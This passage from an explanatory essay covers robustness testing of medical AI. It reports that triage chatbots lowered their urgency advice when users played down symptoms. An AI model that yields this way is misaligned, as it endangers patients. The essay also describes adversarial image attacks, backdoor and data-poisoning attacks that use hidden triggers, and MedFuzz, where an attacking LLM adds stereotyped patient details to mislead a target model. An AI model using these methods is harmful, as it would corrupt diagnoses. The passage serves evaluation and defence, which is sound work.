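Much of the medical debate began with *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 article in *Science* by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues. They argued that US health care gives many people a motive to fool a model. The table combines their hypothetical examples with some from the 2018 paper.

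| Who alters the input | What they alter | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| A dermatologist paid per procedure | Photographs of moles that an insurer's model checks before the insurer pays for removal | Payment for needless operations |
| An insurer that must cover surgery if a model confirms diabetic retinopathy | Retinal photographs showing mild disease | Fewer operations to pay for |
| A company running a drug trial | Scans taken after treatment, which an algorithm scores | A better result for its drug |
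| A doctor whose patient badly needs an opioid | Codes or phrases in the patient's record | Approval from a model that would have refused |

Most of these people handle the data as part of their work, so they would not have to break into anything. The doctor in the last row isn't acting for personal gain.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues also point to existing billing practices. They put medical fraud at $250 billion and describe "upcoding", in which providers bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Other practices are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome, such as high blood pressure, rather than the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to refuse a claim for the syndrome. Each code is accurate, but the doctor has chosen the combination to get the claim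 paid. These practices show that people shape their inputs when money depends on the output, though none requires an attack on a neural network.

### What the experiments found

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues tested whether adversarial attacks on medical AI were technically possible. They trained three networks, one each to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. They then measured the networks' accuracy on altered images.

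| Test images | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible patch designed to mislead, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Visible patch from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control, using patches taken from the images that the model had most confidently assigned to the wrong answer the researchers wanted. These patches did far less harm than the designed ones, so covering part of the picture explains only a little of the damage. A check on the model's confidence would not have caught the white-box attacks, because its average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%.

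In their black-box tests, Finlayson and colleagues assumed a fairly well-informed attacker, because they designed the adversarial changes on a separate network with the same architecture as the target. They argue that an attacker could often guess the architecture, since most successful medical image models adapt one of a few standard networks.

Later work has found the same weakness in other kinds of image. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites tests in which changes limited to 0.004, about one grey step in 255, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI. According to *LatAtk*, a paper on attack methods, Ma and colleagues found that smaller changes can fool a model on medical images than on everyday photographs, but that the altered images are easy to detect because the changes extend well outside the diseased area. However,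 *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) warns that defences built for small pixel changes may be inadequate against realistic alterations made with an image generator.

### The fragile features behind the errors

Mouton and colleagues, whose tissue classifier did so badly on corrupted images, designed their study to explain why an accurate model would depend on details that nobody can see. They divide the patterns a network learns into robust and nonrobust features. A robust feature still points to the right diagnosis after the worst allowed change to the image. Nonrobust features, which look like noise to a person, predict the diagnosis in ordinary images, but a tiny change can make them point to a different one.

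The researchers tested whether nonrobust features carry real information by training a new network on images in which only those features matched the labels. To make these images, they took the training images that an ordinary network classified correctly and picked a wrong class at random for each. They altered each image, within the 4/255 limit, until the ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then relabelled it to match. A specialist would see ordinary-looking images with the wrong labels. The new network could learn nothing useful from them except the nonrobust features.

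The researchers tested this new network on the original images with the correct labels. Its balanced accuracy was 59.2% on tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The invisible patterns therefore predict disease, at least in images from the same source.

They also trained networks to ignore those patterns. In adversarial training, the program searches for harmful changes to the images while the network is learning, and the loss penalizes the network whenever its answer to the altered image differs from its answer to the original. This took roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. The table compares balanced accuracy on two of the five datasets. The corrupted images come from MedMNIST-C, and the attacked images were made with a strong combination of several attacks.

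| Images | Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | About 0% |
| Tissue | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% | About 0% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% | 59.0% |

The networks trained only on nonrobust features also scored about zero under attack, and on most corrupted datasets they did little better than guessing. Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered scores on clean images by 2 to 12 points. On most of the datasets, it raised scores on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points.

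The pneumonia dataset was the exception, because the adversarially trained network did not perform best on its corrupted X-rays. This is a concern for the pneumonia company, since this dataset is the closest to its own. The network still had a balanced accuracy of 73.9% under attack, compared with 83.7% on clean X-rays.

The tissue results also show that adversarial and corruption tests can't replace each other. The adversarially trained network did better on attacked images (57.5%) than on corrupted ones (45.8%), because blur or a stain can change pixels by far more than 4/255. An adversarial test can also miss shortcuts, such as the left and right markers that misled DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 detector. These markers are large and bright, so a model that relied on them might well withstand any invisible change.

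### Is the trade worth making?

Mouton and colleagues would avoid nonrobust features where developers expect the data to shift and where safety and interpretability matter most, and keep them where accuracy on familiar data is the only goal. Finlayson and colleagues had raised a related ethical concern in 2018, that a hospital installing the more robust model may accept extra wrong diagnoses in ordinary patients to protect against an attack that may never come.

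A rough calculation helps. Suppose the pneumonia company's ordinary model is wrong on 10% of normal X-rays and on all attacked ones, while an adversarially trained version is wrong on 14% and 35%. If a is the share of X-rays that someone has attacked, the two models make equally many errors when

0.10(1 − a) + a = 0.14(1 − a) + 0.35a,

which gives a = 0.058. Attackers would have to alter nearly 6% of all the X-rays before the robust version made fewer mistakes. In an emergency department that is hard to imagine. For an insurer's model that checks photographs sent in by the people it pays, it is less far-fetched.

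The calculation leaves out any gain on blurred or noisy images, which could justify adversarial training even if no one ever attacks the system. But there may be easier ways to get that gain. Mouton and colleagues did not train their ordinary networks on corrupted images, and they acknowledge that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

### How much a pass proves

If the search finds a harmful change, the model has a weakness, but if it finds nothing, either the model is robust or the search may have been poor. Some defences work only by hiding the information that the search program uses to choose its next step. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis that quickly broke a series of promising defences of this type. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) write in *Lost in Vagueness* that a network adversarially trained on poor-quality data can look more robust than it is when the tester uses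 a weak attack. New attacks also keep appearing, in what *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* calls an "arms race" with new defences. A developer who reports a pass should therefore say which attacks the team tried and whether it adapted them to the model's defence.

A certified bound avoids this problem. It is a mathematical proof that no change within a given limit, found or not, can alter the model's answer for a particular image. The largest limit for which this is true is sometimes called the maximal safe radius. The certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model gets right and for which the proof holds. Together with an attack, it brackets the quantity the tester wants:

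certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried.

If the pneumonia model still gets 650 of 1,000 X-rays right under the strongest available attack, and the proof guarantees correct answers on 400, its true worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 65%. Trying more attacks can only narrow this range from above, and a better proof from below.

A proof that a model's answer stays the same under pixel changes of up to 4/255 does not cover a rotated image or a new scanner, and it doesn't show that the answer is correct. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the methods that came with such proofs in 2018 worked only on small datasets or were not accurate enough. Xian and colleagues caution that theoretical guarantees don't necessarily hold in the varied conditions of medical practice.

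### Poisoned training data

All the attacks so far alter an input to a finished model. A poisoning attack instead alters the training data, so the model learns the fault. Poisoning the data once can affect every patient the model is later used on, while an attacker who alters inputs has to do it again for each patient or find one change that works on many.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that teach the model to give a chosen answer whenever a particular trigger appears, such as a faint pattern in the image. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. A clinical validation study will not detect the backdoor, because none of its patients' images contain the trigger. A search for small image changes that cause errors may also miss it if the trigger is larger than the changes the search considers.

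*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* reports studies in which 100 to 500 poisoned examples were enough to compromise a model, regardless of the dataset's size. If so, adding more clean data does not prevent the attack. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a hospital network whose model misses early lung cancers because an insider slipped 250 poisoned images into a training set of a million.

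Cruder poisoning makes a model worse. In *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026) tampered with data from 1,084 participants in a Parkinson's disease study, and their classifiers' accuracy fell by 10% to 20%. Ordinary validation on clean patient data could catch a drop of that size. To guard against backdoors, a company has to know where its training data came from and who could have changed them.

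### Would anyone do this in a hospital?

Critics say adversarial testing studies the model in isolation from the system around it. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the usual threat models make unreasonable assumptions about real systems, and that if those assumptions held, the system would have a bigger security problem than its model. Someone who can secretly edit X-rays in a hospital's archive can also delete them, or replace them with another patient's. Criminals also have simpler ways to make money, such as ransomware. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that cyberattacks on health care have reached unprecedented levels and that radiology departments are especially vulnerable.

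An attacker could also fabricate the whole image. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half generated by AI. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed that some images were AI-generated before they knew the study's purpose. If fabricated images are this convincing, few fraudsters would bother to calculate an invisible change to a real one.

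This is a strong objection to using white-box tests to judge everyday risk, but it does not show that adversarial attacks can be ignored. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect an image swapped in from a different patient. A small adversarial change leaves the patient's identity intact. The objection also depends on the attacker being an intruder, whereas the dermatologist in their example takes the photograph herself.

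Evidence from outside medicine is mixed on whether adversarial attacks are feasible in practice. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed how people use AI and found that researchers assume attackers have more access to training data and more chances to query the model than they do in practice. Yet a black-box attack that needs fewer than 100 queries could have targeted 28.8% to 44.4% of the models in the sample.

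Another argument for adversarial testing is that it is useful even if no attacker exists. Mouton and colleagues' ordinary networks scored well on clean images while relying partly on patterns that a tiny change could reverse, and a clean test set would not have exposed this. But a company mainly worried about blur or a new scanner would learn more by testing for those directly.

When someone stands to gain from manipulating the input, the best protection may be a check outside the model. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest that the camera or scanner store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured. If the image that reaches the model has a different fingerprint, someone has changed it. This detects any later alteration, but it doesn't detect a person tilting the camera or putting something in front of the lens.

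There is still no well-documented case of a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found one, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, from August 2026, still describes the malicious use of adversarial changes to images as a theoretical possibility. The website AI Security Wire claims in its *Incident Report* that an attacker altered 340 to 400 chest X-rays at an English hospital trust in 2026. The report names neither the trust nor the software maker, so readers cannot check the claim, and it should not count as evidence. However, a hospital that keeps no fingerprints of its images would have little chance of noticing an invisible change, so the lack of known cases is not strong evidence that none have occurred.

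## Testing medical language models

The invented pneumonia model takes an X-ray and returns a number between 0 and 1. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes any text a person types, sometimes with an image, and writes text in reply. Both clinical validation and robustness testing are harder for an LLM because its inputs and outputs vary much more.

### Open-ended input and varying output

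The company validates the pneumonia model by sampling patients, but for a chatbot it would also have to sample the ways patients write, since two people with the same illness may describe it differently. In a conversation, each message after the first also depends on the chatbot's last reply, so nobody can collect all the inputs in advance.

The right answer can also be hard to define. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes only that they feel dizzy. The chatbot should first ask a follow-up question. If the user then reports weakness on one side of the body, it should send them for emergency care. If they only skipped a meal and quickly recovered, brief advice may be enough.

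Testers often use another LLM to score written answers. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, had two LLMs sort free-text advice on how soon to seek care into four levels of urgency. The two disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to one set of questions. That much disagreement can hide small differences in accuracy.

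The output varies as well. An LLM usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. The average loss therefore has to cover the model's possible answers as well as the patients:

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(a, y)], with (x, y) drawn from P and a drawn from the model's possible answers to x.

Two chatbots with the same average accuracy can behave very differently. Suppose each gives the right answer 80% of the time on 100 questions. The first is always right on the same 80 questions and always wrong on the remaining 20, while the second has an 80% chance of being right on each question. If a patient asks the second chatbot the same question twice, there is a 32% chance that one answer will be right and the other wrong.

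Testing whether a medical language model is consistent requires asking it each question several times and counting how often its answers agree. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* reports 10 runs per question for five models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest mean accuracy (87%) and the lowest standard deviation (0.34), which the study interprets as consistency. But if right answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, an accuracy of 87% gives a standard deviation of √(0.87 × 0.13), or 0.34, however the errors are distributed. The figures for the other four models fit the same formula. The standard deviations therefore follow from the accuracies and do not show whether a model repeats its answers.

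### What an exam score measures

LLMs do very well on medical exam questions. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models in September 2026, and the best scored 94.7% on MedQA, a widely used set of questions from the US licensing exam.

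An exam score is not a clinical validation result. An exam does not test a model for an intended use, on a sample of patients or in a clinic, and the question writer has already picked out the findings that matter. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* describes a study of 21 models that shows how much this selection helps. All of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they did consistently worse at earlier steps, such as listing the possible diagnoses. The study used only 29 written cases, according to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*, but the models included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus.

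An exam score does not measure robustness either, because the tester has not altered the questions. But exam questions are a convenient starting point for robustness tests because they come with an answer key. A tester can change a detail that should not affect the answer and see whether the score falls.

### Rewording the question

Tamponi and colleagues point out that text can change at the level of characters, words or whole sentences, through typing errors, substitutions or a different style. Hospital notes vary widely in style, and abbreviations make up 19% of the words in one large collection. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues rewrote MedQA questions in other styles while keeping the clinical information. They tested nine models and describe LLMs of all sizes as fragile when the models have to give a diagnosis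 in their own words.

It is hard to reword a case without changing its meaning. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had an LLM rewrite 60 cases as patients might tell them, with instructions to add and remove nothing. A physician checked the rewrites and found that eight had changed the content or the urgency. One added that the patient had no laboratory results, and four toned down signs of urgency. Without that check, the researchers might have counted correct answers to the changed cases as errors.

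### Removing images and changing the options

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Readiness* that high scores on medical benchmarks do not directly reflect readiness for real use. They gave multiple-choice questions from two medical journals to models that read both text and images. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. A high score on the *JAMA* questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can read medical images.

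Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would average 20% accuracy. For another test, they chose 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct.

| Questions and change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
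| 175 questions, unchanged | 66.3% | 67.4% | 61.7% | 46.3% |
| Options reordered | 70.9% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 46.9% |
| Image removed | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 3.4% |
| Image removed, options reordered | 32.0% | 33.1% | 31.4% | 0.6% |
| Image removed, all wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 20.0% | 17.1% | 20.0% | 2.3% |
| 40 questions, unchanged | 83.3% | 80.8% | 76.7% | 36.7% |
| Image swapped | 51.7% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 41.7% |

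Reordering the options did little harm when the image was present. Only o4-mini, a smaller model, did worse, losing 3.4 points, or six questions. This fits badly with the paper's introduction, which lists reordering among the trivial changes that cause large shifts in predictions. The models may have changed many individual answers without changing their totals, but the published tables give only accuracy.

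When the image was missing, GPT-5 still picked the right option almost twice as often as chance would predict. When the wrong options were also replaced with irrelevant ones, its score fell to exactly 20%, the rate expected by chance, so its advantage had come from the original set of options. The model may have memorised some of these public questions, or it may have used the fact that exam writers often choose wrong options closely related to the right one. Either would be a shortcut, like the imaging models' reliance on hospital markings.

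Gu and colleagues told the models to reply only with one of the options, so a model that followed instructions had to guess when it had no image. GPT-4o usually refused, which is the safest behaviour, and scored 3.4%. In the paper's combined robustness score, a drop in accuracy after the image is removed also counts as fragility, although a model that relies on the image should do worse without it.

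The test with swapped images gives stronger evidence, because GPT-5 lost 32 points even though the models had everything they needed to answer. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. Testing doctors on the same 40 questions would have shown how much harder. They also found that newer models did better than older ones even under the altered conditions, so the rising benchmark scores reflect some real progress.

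### Removing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced only the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions. Bedi and colleagues reasoned that a model that had worked out the answer from the case should notice that it was missing and choose the new option.

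| Model | Original | Right answer replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The sizes of the drops are uncertain because there were only 68 questions, so each counts for about 1.5 percentage points. The published confidence intervals don't help much, because their limits are all multiples of 1/74, which suggests that the researchers calculated them on a different set of 74 questions.

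Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns more than their scores suggest. But a model could also fail because it tends to avoid the phrase "none of the other answers". *None of the Others* (2025), which introduced the technique on general exam questions, found that some models did worse than random guessing, and suggests that they had probably learned in training that this option is rarely correct. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that such options lower LLMs' scores even when the models have the necessary knowledge. Bedi and colleagues could have checked for this tendency by also adding the phrase as a wrong option.

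The results are also old for this field. The study left out GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. No one appears to have published a repeat of the same test on models from 2026.

The closest is Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment, in which they removed all the options and asked the models to answer in their own words. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models with special medical training lost the most. Removing the options avoids the awkward phrase, but some exam questions make little sense without them. An LLM also judged whether each free-text answer matched the answer key, and it may have rejected some reasonable answers.

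To test for memorisation, Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked the models to reconstruct each question from its answer options alone. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four, but their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found no detectable difference in performance between published questions and new ones that experts had written for the study. Memorisation therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the high exam scores. Different models in the genetics study made identical mistakes on the hardest questions, so a doctor who checks one chatbot's answer against another's may be falsely reassured.

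### Misleading patient details

The tests described so far apply the same change to every question. *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) instead used an LLM to search for the details most likely to mislead each model, similar to adversarial testing of images. The attacking model, GPT-4, was given the correct answer to a MedQA question. It added facts about the patient, such as income, origin or habits, that might suggest a wrong option by appealing to stereotypes. These additions had to leave the correct answer unchanged. If the target model still answered correctly, GPT-4 used the target's reasoning and stated confidence to try again, up to five times.

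In one example, the patient is a six-year-old boy with sickle cell disease. The attacker added that his family was poor, that his parents were immigrants from a region where another blood disorder, HbC, is more common, and that they used herbal remedies. The target, GPT-3.5, then changed its answer from sickle cell disease to HbC.

Ness and colleagues ran the attacks on 1,181 questions and seven models. Each round of attacks lowered accuracy further, but by less each time. They show these drops only in a graph, without exact figures. After five attempts, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored about as well as the average human candidate (76.6%). When an attack on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 succeeded, the model's written reasoning left out all of the added details in 10% to 20% of cases, so a doctor reading it would not have learned what had changed the answer.

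A model might also switch answers simply because the question got longer. To test this, the researchers took a successful attack and generated 30 control versions with harmless details of the same length and grammar. Write d for the change in the model's probability of choosing the right answer after the attack, and dᵢ for the change after control version i, both without regard to sign. Then

p = (number of control versions with dᵢ ≥ d) / 30.

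A small p-value means the content of the added details mattered. In the sickle cell example, no control version had as large an effect as the attack. The other cases the team's doctors picked out had p-values of 0.1 or more, so chance could explain those results.

Doctors reviewed only ten of the successful attacks from one run, so the overall results depend on GPT-4 having followed the instruction not to change the right answer. The sickle cell example is debatable because the attacker gave the boy a sibling with an inherited blood disorder, and family history is legitimate evidence. MedFuzz shows that irrelevant details can mislead these models, but not how often details that patients actually mention would do so. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and there appears to be no published rerun on newer ones.

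### Long conversations

A chatbot can give good advice in its first reply and withdraw it in the next. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots, which advise people how urgently they need care, with more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation in several languages. The chatbots ran on ChatGPT, Claude or MedGemma, an open model with medical training. When a simulated user played down a symptom without adding new information, chatbots built on all three models tended to advise less urgent care and end the conversation.

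In a deployment in Kenya, the chatbot initially kept its urgent advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After the developers added rules to the prompt and changed how the software around the model routed messages, the versions based on ChatGPT and MedGemma kept it in all nine. The prompt rules alone were not enough. Nine scenarios is a small sample, and if the developers used the same ones to find the fault and to check the repair, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the chatbot would handle other conversations.

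User ratings would probably not have revealed this failure. Someone who has just played down a symptom will find an agreeable reply helpful, and *SIM-UT* cites research in which people rated such replies better and more trustworthy.

### Are altered exam questions too artificial?

Some of these tests ask a model to choose from five diagnoses and "none of the other answers". Patients don't present their problems this way, so critics can fairly object that the tests measure exam technique. Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined this objection using a study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product. According to *CARE-Bench*, that study, by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases suitable for care at home. The study required single-letter answers and banned clarifying questions.

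The 51.6% figure comes from only four written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. ChatGPT Health underestimated 33 of the 64 versions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues first wrote their own cases and found that the answer format strongly affected some models. On a severe asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25 runs. Two Claude models were right in all 25 runs in both formats.

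They then ran six models on all 60 of the original study's basic cases, with a different result.

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Accuracy, 60 cases | Urgency underestimated, 4 emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the study's rules | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | Not reported |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

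This time the most natural format had the lowest accuracy, partly because of the scoring. Every free-text answer scored as underestimating an emergency had recommended same-day care, which the judges classed as care within 24 to 48 hours. Sixty percent of free-text answers also told the patient to go to an emergency department if some further sign was present, and a single-message test cannot show what happens next.

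Critics are therefore right that a failure rate from one format should not be taken as the rate in use. But the artificial format did not consistently make models look worse, so they cannot assume that a model with a bad result would do better with real patients. Asking whether each change to the test could happen in practice is more useful. Images sometimes fail to upload, and patients sometimes mention irrelevant details or play down symptoms. A doctor may also ask a model to choose from a shortlist that does not include the patient's disease, which is similar to a test question with the right answer removed.

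### Lay users with a chatbot

None of these tests includes a person who has to use the answer. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, and had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group who could use whatever they would normally use at home.

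| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

Participants with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had the necessary knowledge about the conditions, but some users left out important details, and some did not act on the chatbot's correct suggestions. A test that gives the model the complete case cannot detect either failure, however the case is worded.

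Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, and the results did not predict how real people would do. Simulations such as *SIM-UT* can expose a fault in the chatbot, but a good result with simulated users does not show that real people will get safe advice.

The study's participants were acting out a script and were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking for missing details. Despite these limits, the random assignment and control group make the study much better evidence about public use than any exam score.

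Trials with users can also reveal faults that a cheaper test should have caught. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which 32% to 59% of participants, depending on group, reported trouble when they made typing errors or used unexpected phrases. The fault was in the component that interprets users' messages. The developers could have found it before recruiting anyone by adding typing errors to sample messages.

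### Clinicians in Nairobi

A model may be more useful to someone who can judge its advice. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for an optional warning and red for a serious concern, which the clinician has to read before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed visit records for errors.

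Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevents one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Diagnostic errors therefore fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that patients recovered better with the tool.

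The researchers' method of measuring errors may also favour the tool, because the reviewing physicians saw only the written record, which AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete. Some of the 32% fall in history-taking errors may come from clinicians writing better notes rather than asking better questions. Several of the paper's co-authors also came from OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. The headline figures, however, use the physicians' ratings, which showed a smaller benefit than LLM ratings of the same visits.

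Many of the problems Penda found involved timing and workload, and rewording exam questions would not have exposed them. Clinicians had to open an earlier version of the tool themselves and used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the new version run in the background. In early tests, the new version gave advice as the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory, when the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Acknowledging one red alert could also set off another about notes the clinician had not finished writing. The benefit grew after Penda began actively encouraging staff to use the tool.

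GPT-4o's score fell 37 points when Bedi and colleagues removed the right answer from exam questions, and it was one of the models that did not help participants in Bean and colleagues' study. In Nairobi, it checked the work of trained clinicians, who could ignore bad advice. Korom and colleagues' results support that use, in a tool that Penda had spent months adapting to its clinics. The results would not justify giving the same model directly to patients.

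## Why passing one kind of test does not imply passing the other

GPT-4o did badly on altered exam questions but was still useful in Nairobi. A model can also do well in clinical validation and then fail when one condition changes. The pneumonia model shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake.

### Six cases from a portable machine

The invented model found 270 of 300 cases. Suppose 294 of those patients were X-rayed on fixed machines and 6 on a portable one, and the model found 267 of the 294 (91%) but only 3 of the 6. The company reports a sensitivity of 90%, which is correct for this mix of machines. A hospital that uses only the portable machine may see a sensitivity of about 50%.

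The six cases barely affect overall sensitivity, which would have been 91% if the model had found all of them and 89% if it had found none. A model can therefore meet an acceptance criterion for overall sensitivity even if it fails at the hospital with the portable machine.

Breaking the results down by machine helps only a little. With 3 of 6 cases found, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 19% to 81%. A model that was 90% sensitive on portable images would find three or fewer of the six cases only 1.6% of the time, so an analyst might become suspicious. But if she checks 20 groups of this size, there is a 27% probability that at least one will look this bad by chance alone. She could also miss a weakness, because a model with a true sensitivity of 50% finds four or more of six cases about a third of the time.

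Measuring a sensitivity of 50% to within ten percentage points either way requires about 96 pneumonia cases with portable images. If these make up 2% of all pneumonia cases, finding that many would take 4,800 patients with pneumonia. Collecting portable images on purpose, which is a shift test, is much cheaper.

### What an average can guarantee

As before, P is the distribution of patients in the validation study, Q is another distribution, and R is the average loss. Write p and q for how often each combination of image and diagnosis occurs under P and Q. Then

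R(f, Q) = E[(q/p) · ℓ(f(x), y)] ≤ max(q/p) · R(f, P), with the expectation taken over P.

The average loss on P therefore limits the loss on Q only through the largest ratio of the two densities. For sensitivity, only patients with pneumonia count and each miss has a loss of 1, so R(f, P) is 0.10. Portable images make up 2% of these cases under P and 100% under Q, so the ratio is 50. The bound on the miss rate is then 50 × 0.10, or 500%, which rules out nothing. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% on portable images, the overall miss rate would have to be 0.2%, which is less than one miss in 300 patients.

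The guarantee is stronger for a hospital with 10% portable images, where the largest ratio is 5 and sensitivity must be at least 50%. The model's actual sensitivity there would be about 87%. For a machine that never appeared in the company's data, p is zero and there is no bound.

*Accuracy on the Line* describes a similar limit from older theory, in which accuracy on two distributions differs by at most the distance between them. One such distance is the most that any event's probability differs between the two distributions. Here the probability of "portable machine" is 2% under P and 100% under Q, so sensitivity could differ by up to 98 points, and this limit is no more useful.

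These limits describe the worst case, which may not occur. If the model works as well on portable images as on fixed ones, the ratio of 50 does no harm. Experiments are needed to find out whether errors do concentrate in unfamiliar images.

### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe one reason a model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may work in different ways, but developers cannot tell them apart by their test scores, so they end up with one of them more or less by chance.

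One of their simpler examples is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 and a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, 23% of the population is infected at once at the peak with the first pair, and 40% with the second.

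For their medical examples, D'Amour and colleagues trained several versions of a model that differed only in one arbitrary choice, usually the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights. They checked that the versions scored about the same on an ordinary test set and then ran stress tests.

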